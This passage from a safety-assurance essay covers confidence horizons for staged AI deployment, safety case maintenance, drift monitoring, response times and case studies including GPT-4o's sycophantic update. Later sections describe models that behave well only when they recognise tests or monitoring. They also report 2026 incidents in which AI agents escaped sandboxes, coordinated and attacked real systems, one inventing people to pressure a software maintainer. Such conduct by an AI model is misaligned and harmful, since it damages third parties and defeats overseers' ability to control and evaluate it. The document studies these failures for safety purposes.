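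Use of software can grow much faster than a fleet of vehicles. If use of a chatbot doubles every three months, total past use does too, and a sixfold increase takes about 2.6 doublings, or just under eight months. The horizon stays at that length however long the chatbot has been running. Sudden releases are even harder to support. A developer that gives a new model to 1% of users for 30 days gathers the equivalent of 0.3 days of full traffic, so its horizon is a day and a half when it releases the model to everyone.

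### Who bears the early risk

Koopman, whose work on safety performance indicators shaped UL 4600, objected to this approach in his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). He argued that bootstrapping from accident-free testing exposes public road users to undue risk, as do arguments that start from a "probably perfect" system. Phased releases of updates have the same problem. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that "safety testing" without a driver in the car is unsafe and that bootstrapping does not fix this.

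The method spreads the risk unevenly. If *P*p is 92% and the amount of use stays constant, the upper bound on the chance of a mishap is 8% in the first month. If that month passes safely, the bound for the second month is about 2.1%, and after ten safe months it is about 0.3% for the eleventh. The people who encounter the system first provide the evidence that reassures everyone after them, and on a public road those first people include pedestrians who never chose to take part.

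Bishop and colleagues thank Koopman for comments on earlier versions, but their paper does not address this objection explicitly. Their central argument comes closest to answering it, by holding that an operator can pace growth so that the risk stays at an accepted level throughout. They call incremental deployment the only sure way to build up evidence of sufficient safety. Strigini (2023) makes a similar point in slides about fleet-level risk, and acknowledges why it is hard to persuade people. They may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, but they are uneasy about being uncertain what that probability is, and nobody wants to defend "gambling with people's lives".

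This helps more with deciding how much risk to take than with deciding who should take it. A regulator can decide to accept a 5% chance of a fatal accident for a technology that may later save lives, but cannot derive that decision from the formula. The two sides also have more in common than the dispute suggests. The first step has no operating record behind it, so it depends entirely on *P*p and therefore on the safety case. Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on vehicle testing. This could mean expanding use only while the indicators attached to the safety case's claims stay within their thresholds, because they may reveal a violated claim before a crash happens. Early road users would then be safer if the indicators covered the relevant fault.

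### Conditions that a general-purpose model breaks

A *P*p of 92% is plausible for a simple emergency brake in a mine. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial confidence that a consumer car is free of faults, so they use confidence in a very low failure rate instead, which works as an approximation for a short early period. In their example, a developer is 80% confident that its car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that a test phase will pass without one. That gives a *k* of 3. The developer could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After these 13 vehicle-months, the nine cars could continue for another 4.3 months.

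A general-purpose model is known to make mistakes, so the chance that it has no faults is zero, and the method can apply only to a narrowly defined mishap. The shop's engineers might be 92% confident that the agent can never pay out more than its account holds, but they have no grounds for similar confidence that its heater advice will never hurt anyone.

Even with a suitable prior, the calculation depends on three conditions.

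**The system must stay the same.** Bishop and colleagues accept that their model applies to consumer cars only between upgrades, which are frequent. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that Google DeepMind expected its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to hold into the near future. A confidence horizon would replace "near future" with an amount of use, but the count would restart with each new model.

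Frequent replacement also removes the upper limit on total risk. If each version has an independent 8% chance of containing a dangerous fault, there is a 28% chance that at least one of four versions released in a year contains one. Giving an unchanged model a new tool has a similar effect, since a mistake that once produced a bad sentence may now delete a file.

**Future use must resemble the past use that produced the record.** A single test car cannot cover every region where the fleet will drive, and summer driving is weak evidence about winter driving. The shop's summer pilot turned out to have the same limitation. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model because people change how they use it as they learn what it can do. The early stages may also leave out the most dangerous users. If the shop tries the agent on its most loyal customers first, the pilot will include few fraudsters.

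**There must have been no mishaps.** One mishap proves that the system has a fault, which removes all the confidence that rested on its having none. This is reasonable for a new car, because if the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong warning. But a car that exactly meets the target has an even chance of an accident by 70 million kilometres, and the method does not yet provide a way to interpret that accident. A chatbot could reach the same even chance within 17 hours if its target were one serious harm in 100 million conversations and it had 100 million conversations a day.

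Low coverage can make this last condition look satisfied when it isn't. Bishop and colleagues would usually prefer to count every failure that could have caused an accident, but they note that analysts may have to rely on reports of serious accidents. If only 3% of mishaps reach the record, a horizon of five times past use shrinks to 0.15 times, and if none do, it shrinks to zero. At 3% coverage, six months of apparently safe heater advice would support less than one further month, even if the engineers had started with the necessary 92%.

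### Tracing a change through the safety case

Some evidence from an old version of a system can still apply to a new one. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid describe a procedure for finding out which evidence still applies. Engineers draw the safety case as a diagram, with lines connecting each claim to its evidence, its assumptions and other claims.

The engineers begin with the damage phase, in which they mark whatever has changed and trace its links through the argument. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads upwards to the claims that rely on it. A changed assumption does more damage, because it also affects every claim below the one it is attached to. In the recovery phase, the engineers choose a repair and rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards. They must then check whether the repair has damaged anything else.

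Kelly and McDermid give the example of a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within five seconds. Analysis of its code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. The engineers then learn that the analysis tool had a flaw. This weakens the claim that the computer responds in time, but the tests still support the claim separately and leave a wide margin. The engineers can correct the tool and repeat the analysis without rebuilding the rest of the case.

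The lines show only where damage is possible, so an engineer has to decide whether it is real. Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down the reason whenever the engineer decides it is not. Their diagrams also leave out some dependencies, such as when one analysis uses another's results, and engineers must trace these separately.

The procedure gives a different answer for each of the three original claims when applied to the shop's new model. The payment system holds any single payment above $200 whichever model requests it, so those test results still apply. The share of off-topic conversations depends mainly on the customers, so the latest sample is still useful, though the engineers should check whether the new model draws people into other subjects. The claim that the agent cannot change customer records fails, because it depended on the old model's difficulty with a form.

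Evidence about a limit outside the model can therefore still apply after the model is replaced. A developer whose safety case rests mostly on the model's own behaviour gains much less from tracing. Nearly every claim in that case assumes a particular set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and retraining may change any of them. The procedure then marks almost the whole diagram as damaged. The marked diagram is still a useful list of what to test again, but it cannot show which behaviours retraining left unchanged.

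Tracing also begins only when someone notices a change. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in British trains that may sound so often that drivers learn to cancel it without thinking. If they do, the safety case's assumption that drivers respond to the warning becomes false, even though no one has altered the train. Similarly, the shop employee who approves refunds above $200 could start approving them without checking after a few hundred requests that all turned out to be fine.

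### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Strict standards accept operating experience as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too severe in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. A small change makes old evidence less relevant but seldom irrelevant, and it is hard to decide how much less relevant. Their solution requires the assessor to state a probability that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

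Several kinds of evidence can support such a statement. Engineers may have removed a known defect, although repairs sometimes introduce new ones. They may have added an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system, so that the new version should fail only where the old one also failed. Or they may have tested the system under conditions deliberately harder than real use.

In one example, a company has driven its cars in city A and wants to move to city B. It is 90% confident, for each city, that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and 95% confident that they are at least as safe in B as in A. It wants to be 95% confident that in B they are no more dangerous than human drivers, whose death rate the example rounds to one per 100 million miles. The formula that Salako and colleagues derive gives the following requirements:

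| Miles in city A without a death | Miles without a death still needed in city B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

A clean record in A greatly strengthens the case that the cars are safe in B, but beyond some point a longer record weakens it. The assessor has left a 5% chance that the cars are worse in B than in A, without specifying when this would be true. In the worst case, they are worse in B exactly when they are almost perfect in A. A very long clean record makes near-perfection in A more likely, and so makes it more likely that B is the dangerous exception. The assessor can avoid this absurd-looking result only with evidence that excellent performance in A makes terrible performance in B unlikely.

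Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply similar reasoning to a car that moves from winter to summer in the same city. They justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse on the grounds that difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios, compared with 14% of winter ones. With 200 summer scenarios completed safely, adding 1,000 safe winter ones raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, and adding more winter ones raises confidence only slightly further.

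The numbers are illustrative, and the paper leaves changes to the car itself for future work. The direction of the change also matters, because the shop moved from summer to winter and so could not have claimed that conditions were no worse.

For AI models, "no worse" is hard to establish because a model can improve in one respect and become more dangerous in another, as the shop's model did when it got better at filling in forms. A higher overall score therefore does not justify applying the old version's evidence to the new one. The engineers have to compare the versions separately for each claim, and for some claims greater ability counts against the new version.

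### Detecting harmful drift

Sometimes the system stays the same while its surroundings change. Suppose a manufacturer discovers in January that one of its heaters can overheat. Customers ask the shop's agent the same question and get the same answer as before, but that answer is now dangerous. A monitor that flags unusual questions would not detect the change.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) studied changes of this kind, in which the relationship between inputs and correct answers shifts. They built a simulator from a survey about mental health in the technology industry and gradually strengthened or weakened particular relationships in the data. This exposed classifier weaknesses that standard statistical monitors missed. Their method finds how far a relationship can shift before the classifier's performance falls below a chosen threshold.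 Engineers can do this before release, but they must already suspect which relationships might change.

Detecting such a shift after release usually requires outcome labels, meaning information about the right answer. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), designed a test that uses these labels to estimate the average error since release. It raises an alarm once that error demonstrably exceeds the error before release by more than a set tolerance. Operators can check the result as often as they like without exceeding the guaranteed false-alarm rate, and they don't need to assume anything about how conditions will change.

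That promise protects operators from stopping a sound model, but it does not limit how long users are exposed to a bad one. Suppose 2% of the agent's heater replies are dangerous for nine months, and then the share jumps to 12%. If the number of replies per month stays the same, the average since release takes more than two further months to pass 4%, even if a heating engineer grades every reply immediately and correctly. Averaging over a shorter period would show the jump sooner but give noisier estimates.

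Rare harms are harder to detect. With 1,000 graded replies from before release, one standard bound puts the true error rate at most 4.3 percentage points above the observed one, with 97.5% confidence. Even sharper bounds wouldn't let engineers detect a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 with so few replies.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels, which are expensive, with many guesses by a second model. Suppose the second model labels 3% of 3,800 heater replies dangerous. On another 200, it labels 2.5% dangerous, while the heating engineer finds 4.5%. The second model's rate on those 200 is two percentage points too low, so adding two points to the 3% gives a corrected estimate of 5%. The correction works on average however bad the second model is, though a bad one makes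 the estimate less precise. The method raised alarms earlier than the alternatives in trials that included a language model, but it needs some true labels in every period.

Two other approaches try to avoid using labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to estimate the original model's errors. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for disagreement between predictive models, and report good results on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital data. These methods can give useful warnings when labels arrive late. But Zhang and colleagues object that label-free guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to validate. In the heater example, several models trained before January would probably agree on the same outdated answer.

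Safeguards can also make it hard to tell whether they were needed. Salako and Muhammad point out that the absence of a crash after a car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to work out what would have happened if the car had not braked. Likewise, when the shop's employee refuses a suspicious refund, the shop may never learn whether the customer was honest.

### Models that learn in use or recognise a test

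All these methods assume that the system stays fixed for at least a while, but a model that learns during deployment would change its weights as people use it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) contrasts such learning with the usual practice of freezing a model, testing it and releasing that version. The essay said that learning during deployment had not yet reached frontier models at scale, so its account of the dangers is a forecast.

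It describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Many people who argue with a refusal have legitimate reasons, and they are more satisfied when the assistant gives in. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change it. It may also learn from security researchers how to break into computers. The results of the pre-release tests are still accurate for the version that was tested, but people are now using a changed version.

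After each update, past operation may no longer support the confidence horizon. The essay suggests requiring the model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and testing it again if it moves too far. This rule would define when the old evidence stops applying. It would protect users only if a small measured distance reliably meant a small change in dangerous behaviour, and the essay acknowledges that methods for setting such bounds are immature.

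Testing the model more often can create a problem if the model also learns from the tests, because it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. The essay describes a hypothetical model that comes to recognise formal questions and systematic probing, and behaves more cautiously in response to them than in ordinary use. The effect of this on the statistics is easy to work out.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 uses. If the model recognised 80% of the tests and behaved well only for that reason, just 600 of them are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to 1 in 200. If it recognised all of them, the tests give no bound. Salako and colleagues could apply test evidence to operation when the tests were harder than real use. Tests are easier than real use for a model that recognises them,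 so they don't support the argument that operation will be no worse.

Staged deployment can provide better evidence than testing, since a real customer's refund request is less likely to look like a test. But a model might also learn to tell when it is being monitored. Its record in monitored conversations would then be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, even on identical tasks. Engineers could check for a difference by secretly sampling conversations that appear unmonitored, where they have access to them. Without that access, a longer record of good behaviour under monitoring would not show whether the model behaves differently when unmonitored.

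## How much harm occurs before a response

When monitoring detects a real problem, the harm continues until someone acts. The delay has four parts. Someone must notice a harmful event, analysts must find its cause, a person with enough authority must decide what to do, and engineers must carry out the repair or restriction. Response time covers the last three parts, from the first noticed signal to a change that stops or reduces the harm.

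### A simple model of the delay

In the heater example, the shop's agent gives about two dangerous replies a day. Suppose an employee reads a random 5% of conversations and recognises every dangerous reply in them. The following calculation illustrates how the parts of the delay add up.

Let *h* be the number of harmful events a day, *s* the probability that someone notices any one of them, and *L* the response time in days. (Here *s* refers to a single event, so it is the same as coverage.) On average, 1/*s* events happen up to and including the first one that someone notices, and another *hL* happen during the response. The expected number before the harm stops is therefore

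1/*s* + *hL*.

If *h* is 2, *s* is 0.05 and *L* is 14, the agent gives 20 + 28 = 48 dangerous replies. Changing one number at a time shows what would help:

| Change | Events up to the first noticed one | Events during the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| The employee reads twice as many conversations (*s* = 0.1) | 10 | 28 | 38 |
| The response takes a week (*L* = 7) | 20 | 14 | 34 |
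| The shop blocks heater questions within a day (*L* = 1) | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| The shop has 100 times as many customers (*h* = 200) | 20 | 2,800 | 2,820 |
| Nobody reads any conversations (*s* = 0) | No limit | No response | No limit |

The number of harmful events before detection does not depend on how often they occur. If detection takes 20 events, a system that causes two a year would go unnoticed for ten years. In a heavily used system, most of the harm occurs between detection and response, so a faster response helps more than better detection. Knight Capital's faulty trading software, for example, lost about $10 million a minute.

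The model optimistically assumes that one noticed event is enough to start a response. If the engineers wait for three, the first term triples and the total rises to 88. The model also assumes that the repair works. If each repair has a 50% chance of working, and after a failure the engineers have to notice the problem again and repeat the whole response, the expected total doubles to 96.

Blocking heater questions within a day prevents 26 dangerous replies that the two-week response would allow, even if the engineers still need two weeks to find the cause. But someone must have the authority to restrict the agent before the analysis is finished.

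### Warnings that come before serious harm

Even with perfect monitoring and an instant response, the formula gives one harmful event, because 1/*s* is never less than 1. The shop may be able to tolerate one dangerous reply, particularly if the customer ignores it, but not one fatal fire. To prevent the first fire, the engineers would have to act on an earlier warning sign, such as a report from a customer who followed the agent's advice that the heater now smells of burning.

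Suppose precursors occur at a rate of *a* per year, someone notices each with probability *s*, and serious events occur at a rate of *b* per year. Noticed precursors then arrive at a rate of *sa*. If all these events occur independently, the probability that a noticed precursor comes before the first serious event is

*sa*/(*sa* + *b*).

Suppose a flaw causes an average of ten precursors a year and one serious event every ten years. If the operator sees a fifth of the precursors (*s* = 0.2), the chance of seeing one before the first serious event is 2/2.1, or about 95%. If the operator sees none (*s* = 0), that chance is zero, and the chance of at least one serious event over ten years is 63%. An operator who sees a fifth of the precursors and fixes the flaw immediately after seeing the first reduces the ten-year chance to just under 5%.

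A slower response reduces the benefit. The warning prevents the first serious event only if none happens during the response. The probability of that is *e*^(−*bL*), with *L* now in years. A two-week response barely changes the 95%, while a response that takes a year lowers it to 86%.

A company has to respond faster as it gains users, even if its product is no more dangerous for each user. With 100 times as many users, there would be 1,000 precursors and ten serious events a year. The company would still notice a precursor before the first serious event 95% of the time, but it would have only a 65% chance of also completing a two-week response before that event.

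If people recognise the significance of only one in ten of the precursors they notice, *s* is effectively 0.02 and the 95% falls to 67%. The precursor must also have the same cause as the serious event.

Precursors matter most when the first serious event is irreversible. A plane crash is irreversible for the people on board, but what investigators learn from it can protect later passengers. Learning from the first event can't protect others when that event does most of the harm the system could ever do, or when nobody can change the system afterwards, as with a model whose weights the developer has published. In these cases, if no one is monitoring for precursors, the only protection is a bound justified in advance.

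### Three responses compared

The table compares the responses of regulators to the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, of the robotaxi company Waymo to its cars passing stopped school buses, and of OpenAI to a faulty update to its GPT-4o model. The dates come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

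| | Boeing 737 MAX | Waymo and school buses | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 29 October 2018: first crash | 22 September 2025: first known violation | 25–27 April 2025: early use and feedback |
| Analysis | 3 December: forecast of further crashes | October: engineers find a cause | Mostly after withdrawal |
| Decision | 13 March 2019: US grounding | 30 October: urgent software fix | 27–28 April: new instructions, then withdrawal |
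| Change complete | 13 March | 17 November | About 29 April |
| Response time | 135 days | 56 days | At most about 4 days |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the first crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, so flight-control software called MCAS pushed it down. According to FlightGlobal, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to deal with such a failure. The FAA also decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software.

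On 3 December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never did so, an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, even with the directive in force. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more, bringing the fleet to 387, before an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

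Waiting might have seemed acceptable because, by a rough calculation, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 3%. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years, and the existing fleet would fly at most about 260 aircraft-years between December and the end of July. The chance would be somewhat higher if the fleet grew gradually, because the same 15 crashes would then occur over fewer aircraft-years.

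The first crash should have cast doubt on that rate. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, and Boeing had delivered roughly 240 by the time of the crash. Even if all of them had been flying since certification, they would have flown fewer than 400 aircraft-years. At the forecast rate, the chance of a crash in that much flying was only about 4%. To accept the forecast, the FAA had to believe either that it had been unlucky or that its directive had made flying much safer.

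The analysis assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. But in a simulator in 2012, years before the first crash, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed four seconds for pilots to recognise and react to this kind of failure. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

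The decision itself is harder to judge. Dickson, who headed the FAA when the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure held its hearings, said the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. The committee replied that Dickson later wrote that the agency had known about the sensor and MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended relying on pilots as a normal part of cockpit design. He also told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details of the crash forecast. An expert panel later concluded that the FAA's method for assessing crash risk after an incident needed a substantial overhaul, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

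After the second crash, authorities in China, Britain, France and several other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no basis in its data for doing so. It changed its mind the next day, after Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths and described physical evidence from the crash site. Unlike the FAA, the other authorities had not waited for data showing that the aircraft was unsafe. Preventing the second crash would have required someone to restrict flying while the evidence was still incomplete. Better coverage of crashes would not have prevented it, because everyone already knew about the first one.

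### Waymo and the school buses

When a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the event is a precursor to a crash that could kill a child. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case about a week after a new software release had reached most of its cars. The release had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting behind or opposite a bus could classify itself as being in the way and drive on.

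Waymo took 38 days to decide on a fix and another 18 to install it everywhere. On 20 November the Austin school district wrote to the company that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 times a week, once while a student was still in the road (Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025)). At that rate, *hL* for a 56-day response is about 12 violations in one school district.

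Five of the violations came after Waymo reassured the district about its software updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, as Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road for about eight hours a day, when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

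Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district's count had risen to 24 by mid-January. It is hard to tell from this whether the fix helped. If about three of the eight weeks since the letter were school holidays, the old rate would have produced seven or eight more violations, and the district counted five. A count that low would occur about a quarter of the time even if the fix had done nothing.

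At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus on 12 January and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Correcting the original software error could not have prevented this. A safety case claiming that the cars stay stopped for school buses would have needed a new analysis of every way they might fail to do so, including wrong advice from a remote assistant.

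In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, the problem may now be largely solved, but solving it took much longer than the original 56 days.

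Cameras on the buses recorded the Austin violations (Education Week, 2026), so the public did not have to rely on Waymo to count its own mistakes. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Few chatbot users have anything equivalent to these cameras.

Waymo acted differently the following spring, when its cars drove into construction zones on freeways. On 20 April 2026, the company's safety committee began reviewing six such events in Phoenix, five of which had happened the day before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars dealt with planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving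 again the next day, this time until engineers had identified and dealt with the root causes. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The second repair took over a month, but passengers were not exposed to the problem in the meantime, so the response time that mattered was one day. Stopping early is not enough if the operator resumes after fixing only part of the problem, as happened after the first restriction. Waymo also limited driving in bad weather while it was still developing a remedy for cars that entered flooded roads, according to a recall notice from NHTSA. It could similarly have limited driving during school hours in Austin, though it would have lost business at busy times of day.

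### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday the company responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

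OpenAI responded quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the earlier version. It could withdraw the update before working out exactly what had gone wrong, whereas Waymo's engineers first looked for the cause and then wrote a fix. Users also noticed the change easily because it was sudden. If the same shift had happened gradually over several updates, it might not have become obvious in a single weekend.

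A harmful update can reach many people in a few days. ChatGPT had about 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. At a hypothetical rate of one harmful conversation per 100,000 users each day, there would be 20,000 in four days and 70,000 in two weeks. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

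Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. The formal tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of these results and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's trial of the update was a form of staged deployment, but it measured approval, and flattery can increase approval. One of the changes in the update had also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A larger trial would have estimated the same misleading measure more precisely. To catch the problem, OpenAI would have needed a test for sycophancy, which its release process did not include.

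OpenAI promised to add one, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the other measurements look good. In the same account, it acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process either. The company already knew about this harm but did not announce a standard test for it until late October, almost six months later.

### Acting before risk crosses a threshold

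Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could respond before any harm occurs. Their hypothetical AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer chooses a threshold, *T*, for how much expected harm the assistant may add, and then follows three policies:

1. Before release, estimate the risk, and do not release the assistant if it exceeds *T*.
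2. After release, keep paying skilled testers to look for weaknesses in the safeguards, and update the estimate with what they find.
3. If the forecast shows risk rising above *T*, strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before it does.

The signal is the time the testers need to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests. A model converts this time into risk by multiplying the expected number of attempts to cause harm in a year by the average probability that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from a success. It then subtracts the same product for a world without the assistant.

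Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five attempts a year and each success would cause $1 billion of damage. The average chance of success is 0.1% without the assistant and 0.3% with it, so the assistant adds 5 × 0.002 × $1 billion, or $10 million, of expected damage a year. If the safeguards stopped working and the chance eventually rose to 1.1%, the added expected damage would be $50 million a year. A developer with a threshold of $20 million a year would have to act when the chance reached 0.5%.

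The developer has time to act because a novice's attempt takes a long time. Clymer and colleagues count only efforts of more than two weeks as attempts, and expect that a novice might need months. If the safeguards fail completely, the risk therefore rises gradually as people exploit the failure. In the paper's example simulation, the risk crosses *T* three months after the failure. The developer allows itself one month to respond, so it has up to two months to notice. The safety case requires a forecast that, even if the safeguards suddenly failed, risk would stay below *T* for at least another month.

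This reverses the usual calculation, as in the refund example, where the response time determines how much harm occurs. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, works out how quickly that much risk could build up, and then has to show that it can respond in less time. The paper's authors call the one-month figure arbitrary. They recommend practising the response before release, which would also show whether a month is realistic.

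Updating is only part of what keeps the risk down in this plan. The developer sets *T* in advance, and the plan rules out publishing the assistant's weights. The developer must also argue in advance that the assistant can add significant risk only through the route the developer has studied. If there is a second route nobody has thought of, the testers will have no requests that would reveal it, and the estimate will not change. The estimate will also stay low if outsiders discover a weakness that the testers miss.

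The risk figures are uncertain too. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model, and many of its inputs are expert judgements about events that have rarely or never happened. The three months also depend on the assumption that a failure of the safeguards would not lead more people to make an attempt. If it did, the threshold would be reached sooner. A developer can choose cautious values to allow for this, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates could produce repeated false alarms.

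The approach works best when harm takes a long time to prepare. If someone could cause large-scale harm within a few days of the safeguards failing, a one-month response would be too slow, and more frequent testing would not help much. Clymer and colleagues leave these threats as an open question.

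## How safety claims were revised after AI agents entered outside systems

Between January and July 2026, AI agents that Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were training or testing broke into outside computer systems, or tried to. Each organisation had reasons to think this would not happen. Their accounts show how people revise a safety argument after it fails. One repair lasted three days, and Anthropic withdrew its first explanation within six weeks.

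### Defeating a claim, an assumption or an inference

A finding can defeat a claim, an assumption behind it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. All three have happened at the online shop. The refund fraud defeated its claim about the $200 limit, and the heater questions defeated its assumption that later customers would resemble those in the summer pilot. The new model's success with the record-editing form defeated the inference that a model that fails in tests will also fail in use.

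The inference behind a safety claim can fail while the claim stays true. If the engineers had first tried the new model on a copy of the website, it would have filled in the form there without changing any customer's address, but they would have lost their reason for believing that the agent could not change one. They could then have narrowed the claim to the old model, looked for new evidence, or withdrawn approval until they had some. Revoking access to the form gave the shop a better argument for the claim, one that no longer depends on the model's abilities.

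This repairs one claim but may leave the same bad inference elsewhere in the safety case. Suppose the case also claims that the agent cannot issue gift cards, because the old model never managed to use that page either. No incident has contradicted this claim, so it looks sound. Kelly and McDermid's tracing procedure would miss the problem because it follows links between parts of the case, and the two claims share no evidence or assumptions, only a way of reasoning. The engineers would have to search the whole case for claims that the agent cannot do something because a model failed to do it in tests.

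### What the organisations had relied on

Most of the incidents began as cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application. Anthropic later found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January.

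AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do with them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people who urged the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

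OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents working on difficult hacking problems got out of their sandboxes, the isolated computers they were supposed to stay on. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, to look for answers. In a separate case, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs that case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

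The claims in the table paraphrase what each organisation later said it had relied on, except in the Medicare case, where the claim is only implied.

| Incident | Claim relied on | Known harm | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | The test environment has no internet connection | Stolen credentials, several hundred rows of one company's data exposed, malicious code run on 15 systems | Live monitor that can end a test, stricter rules for partners, new tests of behaviour |
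| AISI | Open internet access is an acceptable risk, as it was with earlier models | None found, but a maintainer had to fend off the attack | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Sandboxes isolate agents from the internet and from one another | Intrusion into dozens of servers, some private data and credentials taken | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, clearer authority to stop a test |
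| OpenAI, Medicare | An agent doing research will use only what is open to the public | Non-public files read, a small test file written, no sign of access to patient records | Australian taskforce and review, help from OpenAI with the investigation |

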